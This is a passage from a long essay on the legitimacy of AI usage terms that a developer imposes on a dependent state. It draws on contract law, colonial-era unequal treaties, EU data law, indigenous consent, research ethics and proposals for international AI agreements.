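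Inequality alone was not enough in Canada either, but the majority required less than Lord Denning had. It did not require overwhelming inequality, grossly unfair terms, or proof that the stronger party meant to exploit anyone. As Girgis (2020) explains, judges assess improvidence as of the day the parties made the contract, so hardship that arises later does not count. Talvia would therefore have to challenge Northgate's power to amend the terms, which was in the contract from the start, and could not rely on the unfairness of the later policing rule.

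The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), called the outcome predictable because arbitration would have cost Heller so much. The reasoning was more controversial. Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but only because it denied Heller access to justice, and he warned that the majority's test would make contracts in general less certain. Justice Côté dissented, describing the freedom to bind oneself by agreement as one of a free people's most important freedoms. She would have sent Heller to arbitration on condition that Uber advanced the money to start it.

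### The unequal treaties

States have agreed to much harsher terms than these. From the 1840s, Western powers and later Japan obtained a series of agreements in East Asia that Chinese nationalists came to call the unequal treaties. The first, the Treaty of Nanking, ended a war between Britain and China in 1842. Chinese officials signed it aboard a British warship while a British fleet threatened Nanjing. China gave up Hong Kong Island, paid 21 million silver dollars and opened five ports. Later treaties capped China's tariffs and granted foreigners extraterritoriality, so their own consuls, not Chinese judges, tried them for crimes committed in China. Under most-favoured-nation clauses, a privilege that one foreign power won went automatically to the others.

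Commodore Matthew Perry used American warships to obtain Japan's first such treaty in 1854. Four years later the American envoy Townsend Harris got a much broader one with almost no force of his own, by warning Japanese officials that the British and French fleets then fighting in China would demand worse. Japan soon did the same to Korea. After a Japanese gunboat clashed with Korean forts in 1875, Japan sent a larger force and obtained a treaty that opened Korean ports and exempted Japanese residents from Korean courts.

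Officials of the weaker state signed the treaty in each of these cases. At the time, a threat of war did not invalidate a treaty under international law, and the rule in article 52 came more than a century after the Treaty of Nanking.

Japan escaped its unequal treaties partly by meeting the foreign powers' conditions. Western governments had defended extraterritoriality by arguing that Japanese law was unfit for their citizens, so Japan adopted European-style legal codes. Britain agreed in July 1894 to give up its consular courts, and the other powers followed. Extraterritoriality ended in 1899, but Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911, after it had defeated China and Russia in war.

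China was more confrontational, and in 1926 it renounced an 1865 treaty with Belgium that allowed only Belgium to propose revisions. Belgium sued in the Permanent Court of International Justice but dropped the case after the two countries negotiated a new treaty. China recovered control of its tariffs between 1928 and 1930. Britain and the United States gave up extraterritoriality in 1943, when China was their ally against Japan.

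Korea had no such chance, because Japan annexed it in 1910. In 1965 Japan and South Korea declared their treaties from that period "already null and void", and they still disagree about whether the treaties were void from the beginning.

Cuba agreed to American terms without any new threat of war. American troops had occupied the island after the United States defeated Spain in 1898. In March 1901 Congress passed the Platt Amendment, which made their withdrawal conditional on Cuba adding terms to its constitution. The terms would give the United States a right to intervene in Cuba and land for naval stations, and would limit Cuba's treaties and public debt. Cuba's constitutional convention tried to qualify the terms, the American government refused, and in June the delegates accepted them by 16 votes to 11. The occupation ended in 1902, but American troops were back by 1906. The two governments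 abolished most of the terms in 1934, though the United States kept its naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

The United States made Cuba an offer if the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, since the troops would have stayed if the delegates had voted no. But Congress itself had declared in 1898 that Cuba ought by right to be independent. Against that baseline, the United States was threatening to withhold something it already owed.

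### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison with AI terms fails mainly because the terms are not backed by military force. Britain could have shelled a city if China had refused the Treaty of Nanking, whereas Talvia would have gone without a data centre it wanted if it had refused Northgate's contract. Calling a developer's contract an unequal treaty therefore suggests a degree of violence that the contract does not involve.

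Some features of the treaties do have counterparts in Talvia's contract. Extraterritoriality put foreigners in China beyond the reach of Chinese courts, and Northgate's usage policy puts part of Talvian policing under rules written abroad. Northgate can amend the contract without Talvia's agreement, which is even more one-sided than Belgium's right to propose revisions. Townsend Harris is probably the closest parallel to Northgate, because he profited from a danger he had not created.

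The home government's position may be worse than Northgate's. If it restricted chip exports worldwide and then licensed them only to countries that accepted its conditions, it would be offering relief from a shortage it had helped cause. That would be a little like the American offer to Cuba, although a country without chips is far freer than one under occupation.

Recent writers who use the colonial comparison tend to focus on gradual dependence. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that countries in the global South risk living under AI rules and systems designed around other people's values. They find the comparison revealing, though they do not claim that exporting regulation is simply colonialism. Drawing on Pettit, they argue that people can be dominated without noticing that anyone has narrowed their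 choices.

They also distinguish deliberate restrictions on people's choices from accidental ones. Northgate's rule against tracking is deliberate. An accidental one might arise if Northgate's models became so cheap and widespread that nobody could afford to build one around Talvia's language and customs. Talvia never signed anything accepting this second loss, and the contract does not mention it.

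*Algorithmic Empire and the New Digital Colonialism* (Appleton, 2025) focuses more on governments. He argues that the American, European and Chinese approaches to governing AI are built into technical systems that operate far beyond their borders, and that early choices can lock other states into dependence. His remedies include keeping room for national AI policy in trade agreements and building the institutions to use that room. On this account, the European Union is also a power whose rules others have to follow, even though it depends on American developers for frontier models.

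Both works make a good case that countries can lose control over their own rules without anyone threatening them. But neither the colonial comparison nor the idea of domination shows that every term a dependent country accepts is illegitimate. A rule against using a model to design weapons might be reasonable even if a foreign company wrote it.

### Whether weak parties could still make bargains

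Defenders of hard bargains raise the hardest problem for this view. If dependence freed Talvia from its contracts, suppliers would have little reason to trust its promises about payment, electricity and security, and a poor country may have little to offer besides those promises.

One way to avoid the problem is to separate enforcement from legitimacy. Talvia might have to pay for its chips and accept that Northgate can end the service, but it could still deny that its signature gave Northgate any right to direct its police. Suppliers would keep their enforceable contracts, but Northgate could also still suspend the ministry's service, and Talvia would have only a moral complaint.

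Another reply depends on the difference between void and voidable contracts. A void contract binds nobody, so Northgate could abandon the deal as soon as someone offered more for the chips, whereas a voidable contract binds both sides until the protected party cancels it. Lord Denning, in the Court of Appeal, called payments voidable when a stronger party extracts them by holding on to goods the owner urgently needs. If dependence made Talvia's contract voidable by Talvia alone, Northgate would have to honor it until Talvia cancelled.

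But Northgate would charge for that risk. If it saw a one-in-five chance that Talvia would cancel after construction, costing Northgate $500 million, it would want about $100 million more from the deal or would build elsewhere. A Talvian government could also wait until the data centre was finished and then threaten to cancel unless it got better terms.

Courts reduce this danger by generally requiring a party that cancels to return what it received and to act promptly once the pressure ends. Those limits would make the right almost useless to Talvia. It cannot give back two years of computing, and it will be under pressure for as long as its hospitals need the models. If it cancelled, the hospitals would lose them.

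A right to strike out particular terms would help Talvia more than a right to cancel the whole agreement. The Supreme Court of Canada invalidated only the arbitration clause in Heller's agreement with Uber. Maritime courts have long done something similar. If a rescuer extracts a manifestly unfair promise from the captain of a sinking ship, the court disregards the promise and sets a fair payment, so rescuers still have a reason to help. An arbitrator could likewise strike out Northgate's power to amend the usage policy unilaterally, while holding Talvia to its promises to pay and to allow reasonable audits. Northgate would lose much less than if Talvia could cancel everything, so it would have less reason to avoid dealing with Talvia.

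But Talvia depended on Northgate just as much when it accepted the audits as when it accepted the power to amend. An arbitrator who upheld one term and struck out the other would need a reason beyond Talvia's dependence, such as the content of the terms or how the parties agreed to them.

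## The view that agreement counts when certain conditions are met

How the parties reached their agreement could supply that reason. On a middle view, a dependent party can consent, but its consent has to meet a higher standard. Talvia may then have consented to some of Northgate's terms but not others, depending on what it knew, what would have happened if it had refused, and how much of the contract it could have changed.

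### What makes consent binding

The philosopher A. John Simmons set out general conditions for binding consent in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998). People who consent must know the crucial facts, or be to blame for not knowing them. They must be competent and intend to change what the parties owe each other. They must also act voluntarily, which for Simmons excludes coercion, undue influence, exploitation and "unfair bargaining advantage". Finally, the content of the agreement must be acceptable. Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to commit a crime or become a slave, however freely someone made it.

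Talvia was competent, knew what the contract contained and meant to sign it, so the dispute is about whether it acted voluntarily. The phrase "unfair bargaining advantage" does not settle that, because anyone who sells something scarce has an advantage, and the entry does not explain when an advantage becomes unfair.

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, is more specific about when silence counts as consent. He imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have tacitly consented, provided that five conditions hold. They must know that the chairman is asking for their agreement. They need a reasonable period in which to object, and it must be clear when that period ends. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and its consequences cannot be "extremely detrimental"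 to the person who objects. If the chairman asked dissenters to cut off an arm, the members' silence would not count as consent. They would still have consented if they were only nervous about speaking to him.

Like the example of Hume's ship, this test supports the conclusion that Talvia's continued use of the models does not show that it accepts the new policing rule. Northgate has to rely instead on the amendment power that Talvia expressly accepted when it signed.

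Simmons also rejects John Rawls's argument that consent to clearly unjust institutions does not bind because such institutions are themselves a kind of extortion. He replies that an institution's injustice need not affect how freely a particular person consents to it. A promise to a villain can bind, unless it is a promise to help with the villainy. If Simmons is right, Northgate's unaccountable power over Talvia is not enough to cancel Talvia's consent, and a critic has to find a fault in how Talvia came to sign or in what it signed.

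Lawmakers and ethics bodies have written more detailed rules for consent between unequal parties. None of them had AI contracts between companies and states in mind, so applying their rules to Talvia is an analogy.

### Clear imbalance in data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets companies process personal data on several legal grounds, including the person's consent. Under Recital 43, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the law, consent should not count "where there is a clear imbalance between the data subject and the controller". The data subject is the person the data describes, and the controller is the organisation that decides how to use it. The recital's main example of a powerful controller is a public authority. The recital also presumes that consent is not free if a company refuses to provide a service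 without it when the service does not require it (GDPR.eu, *Recital 43 Freely given consent*).

Germany's competition authority applied these rules to Facebook. Facebook's owner, Meta, collected data about users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linked this data to their Facebook accounts. A German court asked whether users could freely consent to this when Facebook dominated the market for social networks.

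In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that users can validly consent to data processing by a dominant company, but that dominance is an important factor in judging whether they have. Users may be unable to refuse without detriment, and the company may be able to impose conditions that the contract does not need. Users must therefore be free to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up the whole service. Meta had to offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", an equivalent service without that processing. It also had to prove that they had consented freely. The Court left the German court to decide whether Meta had met this standard.

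The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that a company cannot defend conditional consent by pointing to an equivalent service from a competitor, according to datenrecht.ch's *EDSA teilrevidierte Leitlinien zur Einwilligung*. On that approach, Northgate could not tell Talvia that it should have gone to a rival.

Under the Court's reasoning, whether Northgate could fairly insist on a term would depend on what the term is for. Northgate probably cannot run a secure data centre without some power to inspect it, so it could fairly make the deal conditional on audits. But it can supply hospitals without regulating the border police. Talvia should then have been able to refuse the policing rule and keep the rest of the contract, perhaps at a higher price.

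The analogy weakens here. Meta wanted the data in order to sell advertising, so a fee could replace what it lost when a user refused. Northgate may object to helping any police force track people, and no fee would compensate it for that. Privacy is also a fundamental right of individuals in EU law, whereas a government can hire lawyers and protect itself in many other ways.

### Unfair terms between businesses

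The EU Data Act extends this kind of protection to companies. Under article 13, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Unfair contractual terms related to data access and use between enterprises*, a term that one business has unilaterally imposed on another "shall not be binding on the latter enterprise if it is unfair". The article covers terms on data access and use, and on liability and remedies for breaching or ending data-related obligations. It applies to contracts concluded after 12 September 2025, with separate rules for older ones.

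A judge first asks whether one side imposed the term. William Fry's *Data Act Deep Dive Part 4* explains that this depends on who drafted it and whether the other side could influence it. A business that signs without trying to negotiate cannot challenge the term later. If one side did impose the term, the judge then asks whether it "grossly deviates from good commercial practice" and is contrary to good faith and fair dealing.

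The Act treats some terms as always unfair. According to Maples' *The EU Data Act's Unfair Terms Rules*, these include terms that exclude liability for gross negligence or give the party that imposed the contract the exclusive right to interpret it. The Act presumes other terms are unfair unless that party can show otherwise. One of these, according to Taylor Wessing's *Unfair contractual terms* (2025), is a term that stops the weaker party from ending the agreement within a reasonable time.

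Because there has been so little time for litigation, these examples are a better guide to the article than case law. They suggest that Northgate's right to suspend a user if it "reasonably believes" that the user has broken the terms would probably be valid, because a judge could review whether the belief was reasonable. If Northgate changed the wording to "if Northgate determines", the clause would come much closer to an exclusive right to interpret the contract, which the Act would make void in a data-sharing agreement.

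According to Inside Privacy's *EU Data Act Regulates Business-to-Business Contracts Relating to Access and Use*, the article does not cover the main subject matter of the contract or the price of the data. A company can therefore bargain as hard as it likes over what it sells and for how much. The article also exempts terms that reflect mandatory EU law. A similar exemption in Talvia's case would protect the bar on certain foreign nationals, because Northgate's home government required it.

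### The prior consent of indigenous peoples

Both European rules concern individuals and firms. The closest precedent for asking a whole community is free, prior and informed consent, which the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007) made a general standard. Under article 32, states are to consult indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions "in order to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their lands. Article 10 prohibits relocating them without such consent.

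The Declaration is not binding. The main binding treaty, Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (1989), requires less. Jaskoski's *Prior Consultation in Latin American Extractives* explains that governments must consult with the aim of reaching an agreement, but may go ahead with most large projects without one. Even if a community refuses to relocate, the convention lets the government move it by following procedures in national law. Jaskoski counts 24 governments that have ratified the convention, 14 of them in Latin America.

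Jaskoski's account of oil production in Putumayo, in southern Colombia, shows how a state can avoid consulting affected communities. In 2008 the interior ministry decided, based on a field visit two years earlier, that no indigenous communities were present in the area of a planned project. It considered only formally recognised indigenous land within the project's "area of direct influence". The environment ministry licensed production in 2009 without consulting anyone. An expansion followed in 2010, and by 2014 it had caused serious environmental harm to indigenous communities. The state then approved a further expansion, again without consultation.

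The Philippine legal group LRC-KsK (2026) examined draft guidelines that raise the same problem. Philippine law already requires consent for projects on ancestral land, and the guidelines would sort these projects into four categories, each with its own consent requirement. A regional official would choose the category, and so would largely decide how much say the community got.

Northgate has a similar power over Talvia. It can add a new restriction to its usage policy, which it may amend alone, instead of proposing it as a change to the main contract and asking Talvia to sign. A rule that requires consent only for "major" changes would not help Talvia much if Northgate decided which changes were major.

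### Undue influence in research ethics

Medical researchers often recruit people who are poor, ill or dependent on the institution that runs the study. *The Belmont Report* (1979), by the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, set out principles for such research, and American ethics committees still use it. It requires consent to be free of coercion and undue influence. It defines coercion as an overt threat of harm, made intentionally to obtain compliance. Undue influence occurs through "an offer of an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture". An inducement that would ordinarily be acceptable may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable.

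American federal rules on research with prisoners apply the idea to people with very few options. A committee must compare the advantages of taking part with the prison's ordinary food, medical care and opportunities to earn money. If the difference is so large that prisoners could not properly weigh the risks in "the limited choice environment of the prison", the committee cannot approve the study. Under this rule, a prisoner's strong wish to take part can be a warning sign.

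Unusually, an offer can fail this test by being too good. Some bioethicists think such an offer should fail only if it also leads to a bad decision, meaning one that goes unreasonably against the person's own values and interests. Paying someone a large sum to join a safe study harms nobody, and refusing to pay it leaves poor volunteers with less money. This narrower test seems right for Talvia too. A critic who objected that Northgate offered too much computing power would in effect be asking for a worse deal for Talvia. The serious worry is that ministers eager to announce a data centre gave the amendment clause very little thought.

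Research ethics also requires an independent committee to check a study's risks before the researchers ask anyone to join, so the volunteer's signature is not the only safeguard. Talvia lacks this protection, because nobody outside the two parties reviewed Northgate's terms before Talvia saw them.

### Five conditions

These rules differ in whom they protect and how strictly, but we can draw from them a short list of conditions for a dependent party's consent:

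1. Information: it understands what the terms require of it and what they let the other side do.
2. A tolerable outside option: refusing might be costly, but would not be disastrous.
3. A real chance to change the text: it can contest particular terms without automatically losing the whole deal.
4. Authority to sign: whoever signs is entitled to bind the people who will live under the terms.
5. A way to revise or leave: it can seek changes later, or withdraw in a reasonable time without ruinous loss.

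The second condition comes from Simmons's test for silence and the GDPR's treatment of detriment. The third combines the Court's requirement for separate refusals with the Data Act's provision on attempts to negotiate. The fourth comes from Indigenous peoples' right to act through their own institutions, and the fifth from the right to withdraw from data processing or research.

Talvia's contract mostly meets the information condition. Talvia's lawyers read the usage policy, the audit clause and the suspension clause, and could work out what each would mean. They could not do the same for the amendment clause, because they could not foresee the amendments. People sometimes validly consent to open-ended powers, as when a patient lets a surgeon deal with whatever turns up during an operation. But the surgeon may act only for the patient's benefit, whereas Northgate's power to amend has no stated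 purpose or limit.

When Talvia signed, its outside option was tolerable because refusing would have left it no worse off than before. All four terms therefore pass at signing. By the second year the outside option was no longer tolerable, so Talvia's position at signing cannot justify every rule that Northgate adds later.

The third condition depends on what happened in the negotiations. Suppose Talvia asked for advance warning of audits, an independent arbitrator for suspensions, and six months' notice of amendments, and Northgate agreed to the warnings but refused to discuss the other two. Of the three clauses, only the audit clause meets the condition. A single usage policy for all customers is a choice, even if Northgate says it needs one, because Anthropic's policy already provides for different restrictions for some governments.

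All four terms meet the authority condition if the minister who signed them had the legal power to do so, although a term that limits the police may also need domestic ratification. The fifth condition, on renegotiation and exit, is harder to meet. Talvia may stop using the service whenever it likes, but its hospitals would need many months to move, and only Northgate can revise the contract. Talvia therefore has very little protection under the contract as written, whatever happens in practice.

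Together, the conditions support the audit clause and the usage policy as it stood when Talvia signed. The suspension clause is a borderline case. It is easier to defend when Northgate enforces a rule that Talvia read in advance, such as a ban on designing weapons, and an arbitrator would make it easier still. The amendment clause does not meet them, and the ban on tracking people depends on that clause. Northgate therefore cannot use Talvia's consent to justify suspending the interior ministry, though it may have other good reasons to refuse to help the border police.

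Northgate's home government drafted the bar on foreign nationals, so Talvia had a real chance to change it only if the two governments discussed it. If they did not, Talvia's signature on Northgate's contract is weak evidence that it consented to the bar.

A contract that is weak on one condition can make up for it by being strong on another. A small lab that can move to a rival's model within a week hardly needs a chance to negotiate, since it can reject a bad amendment by leaving. This is why most adhesion contracts trouble nobody. The more a party depends on its supplier, the more it needs some control over the terms and later changes to them.

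### Whether communities can in fact refuse

Conditions like these are useful only if a party that wants to refuse can. The longest record of applying such conditions to whole communities comes from Indigenous consent, though the evidence is mostly case studies rather than counts of refusals.

The closest thing to a refusal rate comes from the Philippines, where the law requires consent, not just consultation. ANGOC's *Free Prior and Informed Consent* (2016), by a coalition of Asian rural development organisations, reports that most if not all of the mines, logging operations and pearl farms that went through the process were able to proceed. Some communities kept most developers out by refusing to take part in the process.

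A high approval rate would not prove that the process is a sham. Developers may avoid places where they expect a refusal, or improve their offers until the community wants to accept. The communities that stayed out may also have already been better organised. Still, if the process gave people a real veto, we would expect some of those who took part to use it.

Latin American communities usually have no such veto. Scholars whom Jaskoski reviews found that national rules generally rule out a consent standard, that states control the consultations, and that communities get too little information about the plans. Peru's 2011 law, which is typical, makes agreement the aim of consultation. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Prior informed consent*, indigenous organisations wanted a right to veto projects, but the state's proposals prevailed. The Latin American record is therefore better evidence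 about consultation than about consent.

The process is poor even as consultation. Wright and Tomaselli's summary of a collection of studies on the region describes a consultation with the Sikuani people in Colombia that the company and the authorities monopolised. In Bolivia, environmental assessments failed to identify all of a project's impacts, so communities were discussing an incomplete account of the effects on them. Jaskoski examined three conflicts in which officials had avoided consultation, and in two of them communities later won in court. The rulings came only after the projects had done substantial damage, and in one case the court let extraction continue. Jaskoski chose cases in which consultation had gone wrong, so they show how officials get round the rules but not how often.

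The political scientist Marcela Torres Wong found that social mobilisation, not prior consultation, was the most effective strategy for protecting fragile indigenous territories from extraction. Powerful indigenous groups used consultation to negotiate money from the state and the companies, while weaker groups could not take part meaningfully. Procedures seem to have helped most where a group already had some bargaining power, which is a reason to doubt that they can replace it.

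This suggests that a right to comment on amendments would do little for Talvia. A right to reject them while keeping the service would be worth much more, because Northgate could not then impose a new rule just by holding a meeting and waiting.

### When the stronger side meets every condition and still wins

A sceptic could go further and say that a dominant party can satisfy any procedure and still get what it wants. Northgate could send Talvia a clear summary, hold three rounds of talks, concede some minor points and collect a properly authorised signature. The contract would look more legitimate, but Northgate would keep every power it cared about. The conditions might even do harm by making it harder for Talvia to complain.

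Meta's dealings with European regulators after the 2023 judgment are a good test of this objection. Meta began offering users a choice between paying for a service without advertisements and consenting to personalised advertisements. In April 2025 the European Commission found that this broke the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, the decision covered March to November 2024, when users had only those two options. Meta appealed, and it maintained in *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025) that the Court had already accepted a choice between a subscription and a free service with personalised advertising.

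Meta had by then added a third option, with less personalised advertisements. *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, criticises Meta for placing this option late in the sequence of screens, after wording and design that suggested to users that the later steps mattered less. Meta could therefore offer every choice the law required and still steer users towards the one it preferred.

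The Meta case only partly supports the sceptic. Meta agreed to present new options in January 2026, and the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) described this as the first time Meta's social networks had offered such a choice. BEUC concluded in March 2026 that the new model was still unlawful. Even if BEUC is right, users had an option that Meta had not offered them in 2023. But getting that option took two and a half years and a regulator that could threaten Meta with repeated fines. Talvia has no such regulator, so it would need an arbitrator or a group of other customers to apply some of the same pressure.

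The objection is also stronger against some conditions than others. Northgate can easily produce documents and hold meetings, so a determined company could satisfy the conditions on information and negotiation only on paper. It cannot do this with the outside option, because a judge could find out whether Talvia's hospitals could keep working without Northgate by asking how long a move would take and what it would cost. An assessor should therefore give more weight to the outside option and the means of leaving than to the number of meetings.

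The weaker side can consent even when the stronger side gets what it wants. Suppose Talvia could have bought similar chips elsewhere and had six months to leave after any amendment, but still accepted Northgate's power to amend because the price was good. Northgate would then have got its clause with Talvia's consent. Anyone who still thought that a foreign company should not write rules for Talvia's police would have to object to the content of the arrangement. Acceptable content is the last of Simmons's conditions, and no procedure can satisfy it.

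## The view that terms can be legitimate without consent

Some rules seem to bind people who never agreed to them. A factory owner has to keep poison out of a river whether or not they promised to, because people downstream drink the water. Some philosophers and lawyers think that authority often works like this, and that we should judge a rule-maker mainly by what its rules do. If they are right, Northgate could be entitled to forbid the border police from tracking people even if Talvia's signature did not count as valid consent. Talvia also could not make a bad rule legitimate by freely signing it.

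### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz spent much of his career on what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", as he put it in *The Problem of Authority*. On his "service conception", a rule-maker has authority over people if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its rules than by relying on their own judgment. Pilots, for example, already have reason to avoid collisions, and they do so more reliably by obeying an air traffic controller.

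*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains two further conditions. Acting well on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself, and the rule-maker must base its rules on reasons that already apply to the people who must follow them. Consent plays a very small part in this account. It may express loyalty to an authority that is already justified, and in marginal cases it may be enough to justify one that nearly meets the conditions.

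Raz was not writing about AI companies, but his conditions support some of Northgate's rules better than others. Talvia has strong reasons of its own to stop people from designing biological weapons, and Northgate may know better than Talvian officials which requests are dangerous because it sees attempts at misuse across all its customers. The ban on police tracking is harder to defend. Northgate may know how often its models misidentify people, but a self-governing country arguably ought to decide for itself how to police its border, even if it decides somewhat badly. If Northgate adopted the ban only to avoid bad publicity at home, the ban would fail the last condition, because Talvia's police have no reason of their own to protect Northgate's reputation.

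*The Role of Authority* raises a more basic objection, that being able to play the role of an authority isn't enough to make someone an authority. A neighbour who handles money far better than you do still has no right to give you orders about your savings. Similarly, Northgate's expertise gives Talvia a good reason to listen to it, but doesn't by itself oblige Talvia to obey.

### Terms nobody could reasonably reject

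Hypothetical consent might supply that explanation. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply this test, we compare the strongest objection anyone has to a principle with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. Bargaining power doesn't count, so Northgate can't defend a term by pointing out that Talvia had nowhere else to go.

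Talvia clearly has no reasonable grounds to reject a ban on designing weapons. The ban burdens Talvia very little, while the people an attack might kill have an overwhelming objection to leaving it out. It would probably be reasonable for Talvia to reject a term that lets Northgate amend the contract alone. Northgate does need to respond quickly when someone finds a new way to misuse its models, but emergency rules that lapse after, say, 90 days unless Talvia or an arbitrator confirms them would meet most of that need.

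Hypothetical consent is not an act of agreement, so the weapons ban can pass the test even if Talvia never agreed to it. But the ban does not need hypothetical consent, because the reasons that would lead everyone to accept it are already reasons to follow it. The test is less useful for disputed rules, since Northgate and Talvia would each say that its own objection to the other's policing rule is the reasonable one.

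### A standard for global institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask what gives bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) the right to make rules for states. They argue that state consent, the traditional answer, is not enough, because many governments are themselves illegitimate and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Even a democracy's consent is not enough, they argue, because a weak democracy would suffer so much outside the WTO that its participation is "hardly voluntary".

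They still presume that an institution is illegitimate without the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. But they would not require every state to consent, since that would give tyrannies a veto. They also doubt that a veto would help weak states much, because powerful states are generally a greater threat to them outside institutions than inside.

Buchanan and Keohane add three substantive tests. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should provide much more. It must also have integrity, so its conduct must broadly match its stated goals and procedures. They cite evidence that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. An institution can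 fall short on one test and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the conditions for legitimacy, so it has to publish usable information, justify its most controversial policies, and let outsiders challenge both its conduct and the standards by which others hold it to account. If it refuses, outsiders may take the refusal as evidence that it does not meet those conditions.

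These tests were meant for bodies that states create, so they fit a company only by analogy. Northgate's ban on tracking violates no human right and may protect several. Its service benefits Talvia's hospitals, though the same service with an independent arbitrator would probably benefit Talvia more at little extra cost. If Northgate let its home government's police do what it forbids Talvia's police to do, it would have the same problem as the Monetary Fund. Northgate's clearest failure is that it can change the rules without giving reasons or answering objections. It could correct much of this by publishing drafts and replying to comments, as many government agencies must, without seeking Talvia's signature on every amendment.

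### When one refusal endangers others

Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state's consent does enough to show that terms are legitimate. In *Against Consent*, Guzman (2012) worries that requiring consent gives each state too much power to block change. Suppose one country could spend $6 million to stop polluting its neighbour and spare the neighbour $10 million of damage. Together they would gain $4 million, but the polluter will refuse unless somebody pays it at least $6 million.

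Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement requires only that the winners gain more than the losers lose. Guzman points out that a consent rule blocks any Kaldor-Hicks improvement that leaves some states worse off, unless the winners compensate them. Compensation gets harder to arrange as the number of states grows, and any of them may hold out for a larger payment.

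Strong states can also use the requirement of consent to protect themselves. King's College London's *Academic argues for rethink on principles of international law* gives the example of the United States, which stopped accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it there.

Besson, however, argues in *Law Beyond the State* that state consent has an important normative role in making international law, even though it cannot explain why that law is valid. A small state may have little to bargain with except its consent. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement may leave the losers with nothing, and Talvia could be one of them. Guzman proposes only that states give more weight to the non-binding standards and rulings of international organisations and tribunals, and he opposes giving those bodies unlimited power. His argument therefore offers little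 support for rules that one company or one powerful government writes alone.

His case is strongest for AI safety. If a country let anyone on its territory train a model that could help design a pandemic virus, it would endanger people everywhere, and its refusal to accept any limits could hardly settle what those people may do about it. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues more generally that international law can have some legitimacy because of its results, even if states did not agree to it under free and fair conditions.

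But a right to prevent harm is narrower than a right to rule. People downstream may stop a factory from poisoning their water without gaining any authority over its wages or opening hours. Other countries might likewise be entitled to stop a dangerous training run in Talvia, but that would give them no say over how Talvia's police use an ordinary model. The argument also applies to Northgate and its home government, because Talvians were never asked to consent to whatever risks Northgate creates for them when it trains its most powerful models.

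### What AI proposals offer and threaten

Several researchers have proposed international AI regimes that would pressure countries to join. Governments would write the rules, and developers would also have to follow them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an international agency that would share AI's benefits and monitor whether countries properly regulate the most advanced systems. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. A country that refused to join would keep its sovereignty but lose the main input for advanced AI.

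*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt, possibly for decades, progress towards AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a twentieth of what Belfield reports for GPT-4. Anyone with more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. This rule would certainly cover Talvia's data centre.

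Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If those outside moved towards superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans, and then use other means to disrupt their work. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the governing council. Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power lies and think a small council could adapt the rules more quickly. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement did not exist when they wrote.

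If the danger is as great as they believe, a halt could greatly benefit even countries that had no part in designing it. Talvia would still have very little control over how the council used its powers. Its decision to join would also be weak evidence of consent, because the coalition would have removed the option of carrying on as before. Guzman compares a similar tactic in the trade talks of the 1990s to a thief's demand for "your money or your life". The new WTO replaced the old trading system, so developing countries had to accept stronger intellectual property rules or lose their place in world trade.

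Generous benefits could make such a bargain fairer. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Leading states could make any of these conditional on safety standards. The paper warns that they could also use the benefits to coerce weaker countries, or withdraw them once those countries relied on them. A share of tax revenue would leave Talvia freer than computing power that someone else could switch off, but it would do less to help Talvia build its own expertise.

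Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are more pessimistic. They expect benefit-sharing to strengthen the leading powers, as it often has in other fields. For instance, poorer countries that provide genetic material for research usually do not get the resulting pandemic products. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, might demand better terms.

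### The nuclear bargains

Nuclear technology is the best historical test of these ideas because, like AI, it is valuable and dangerous, and a few states controlled it first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states' incentives to join an AI agreement may depend heavily on how far the leader is ahead of the next state. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs.

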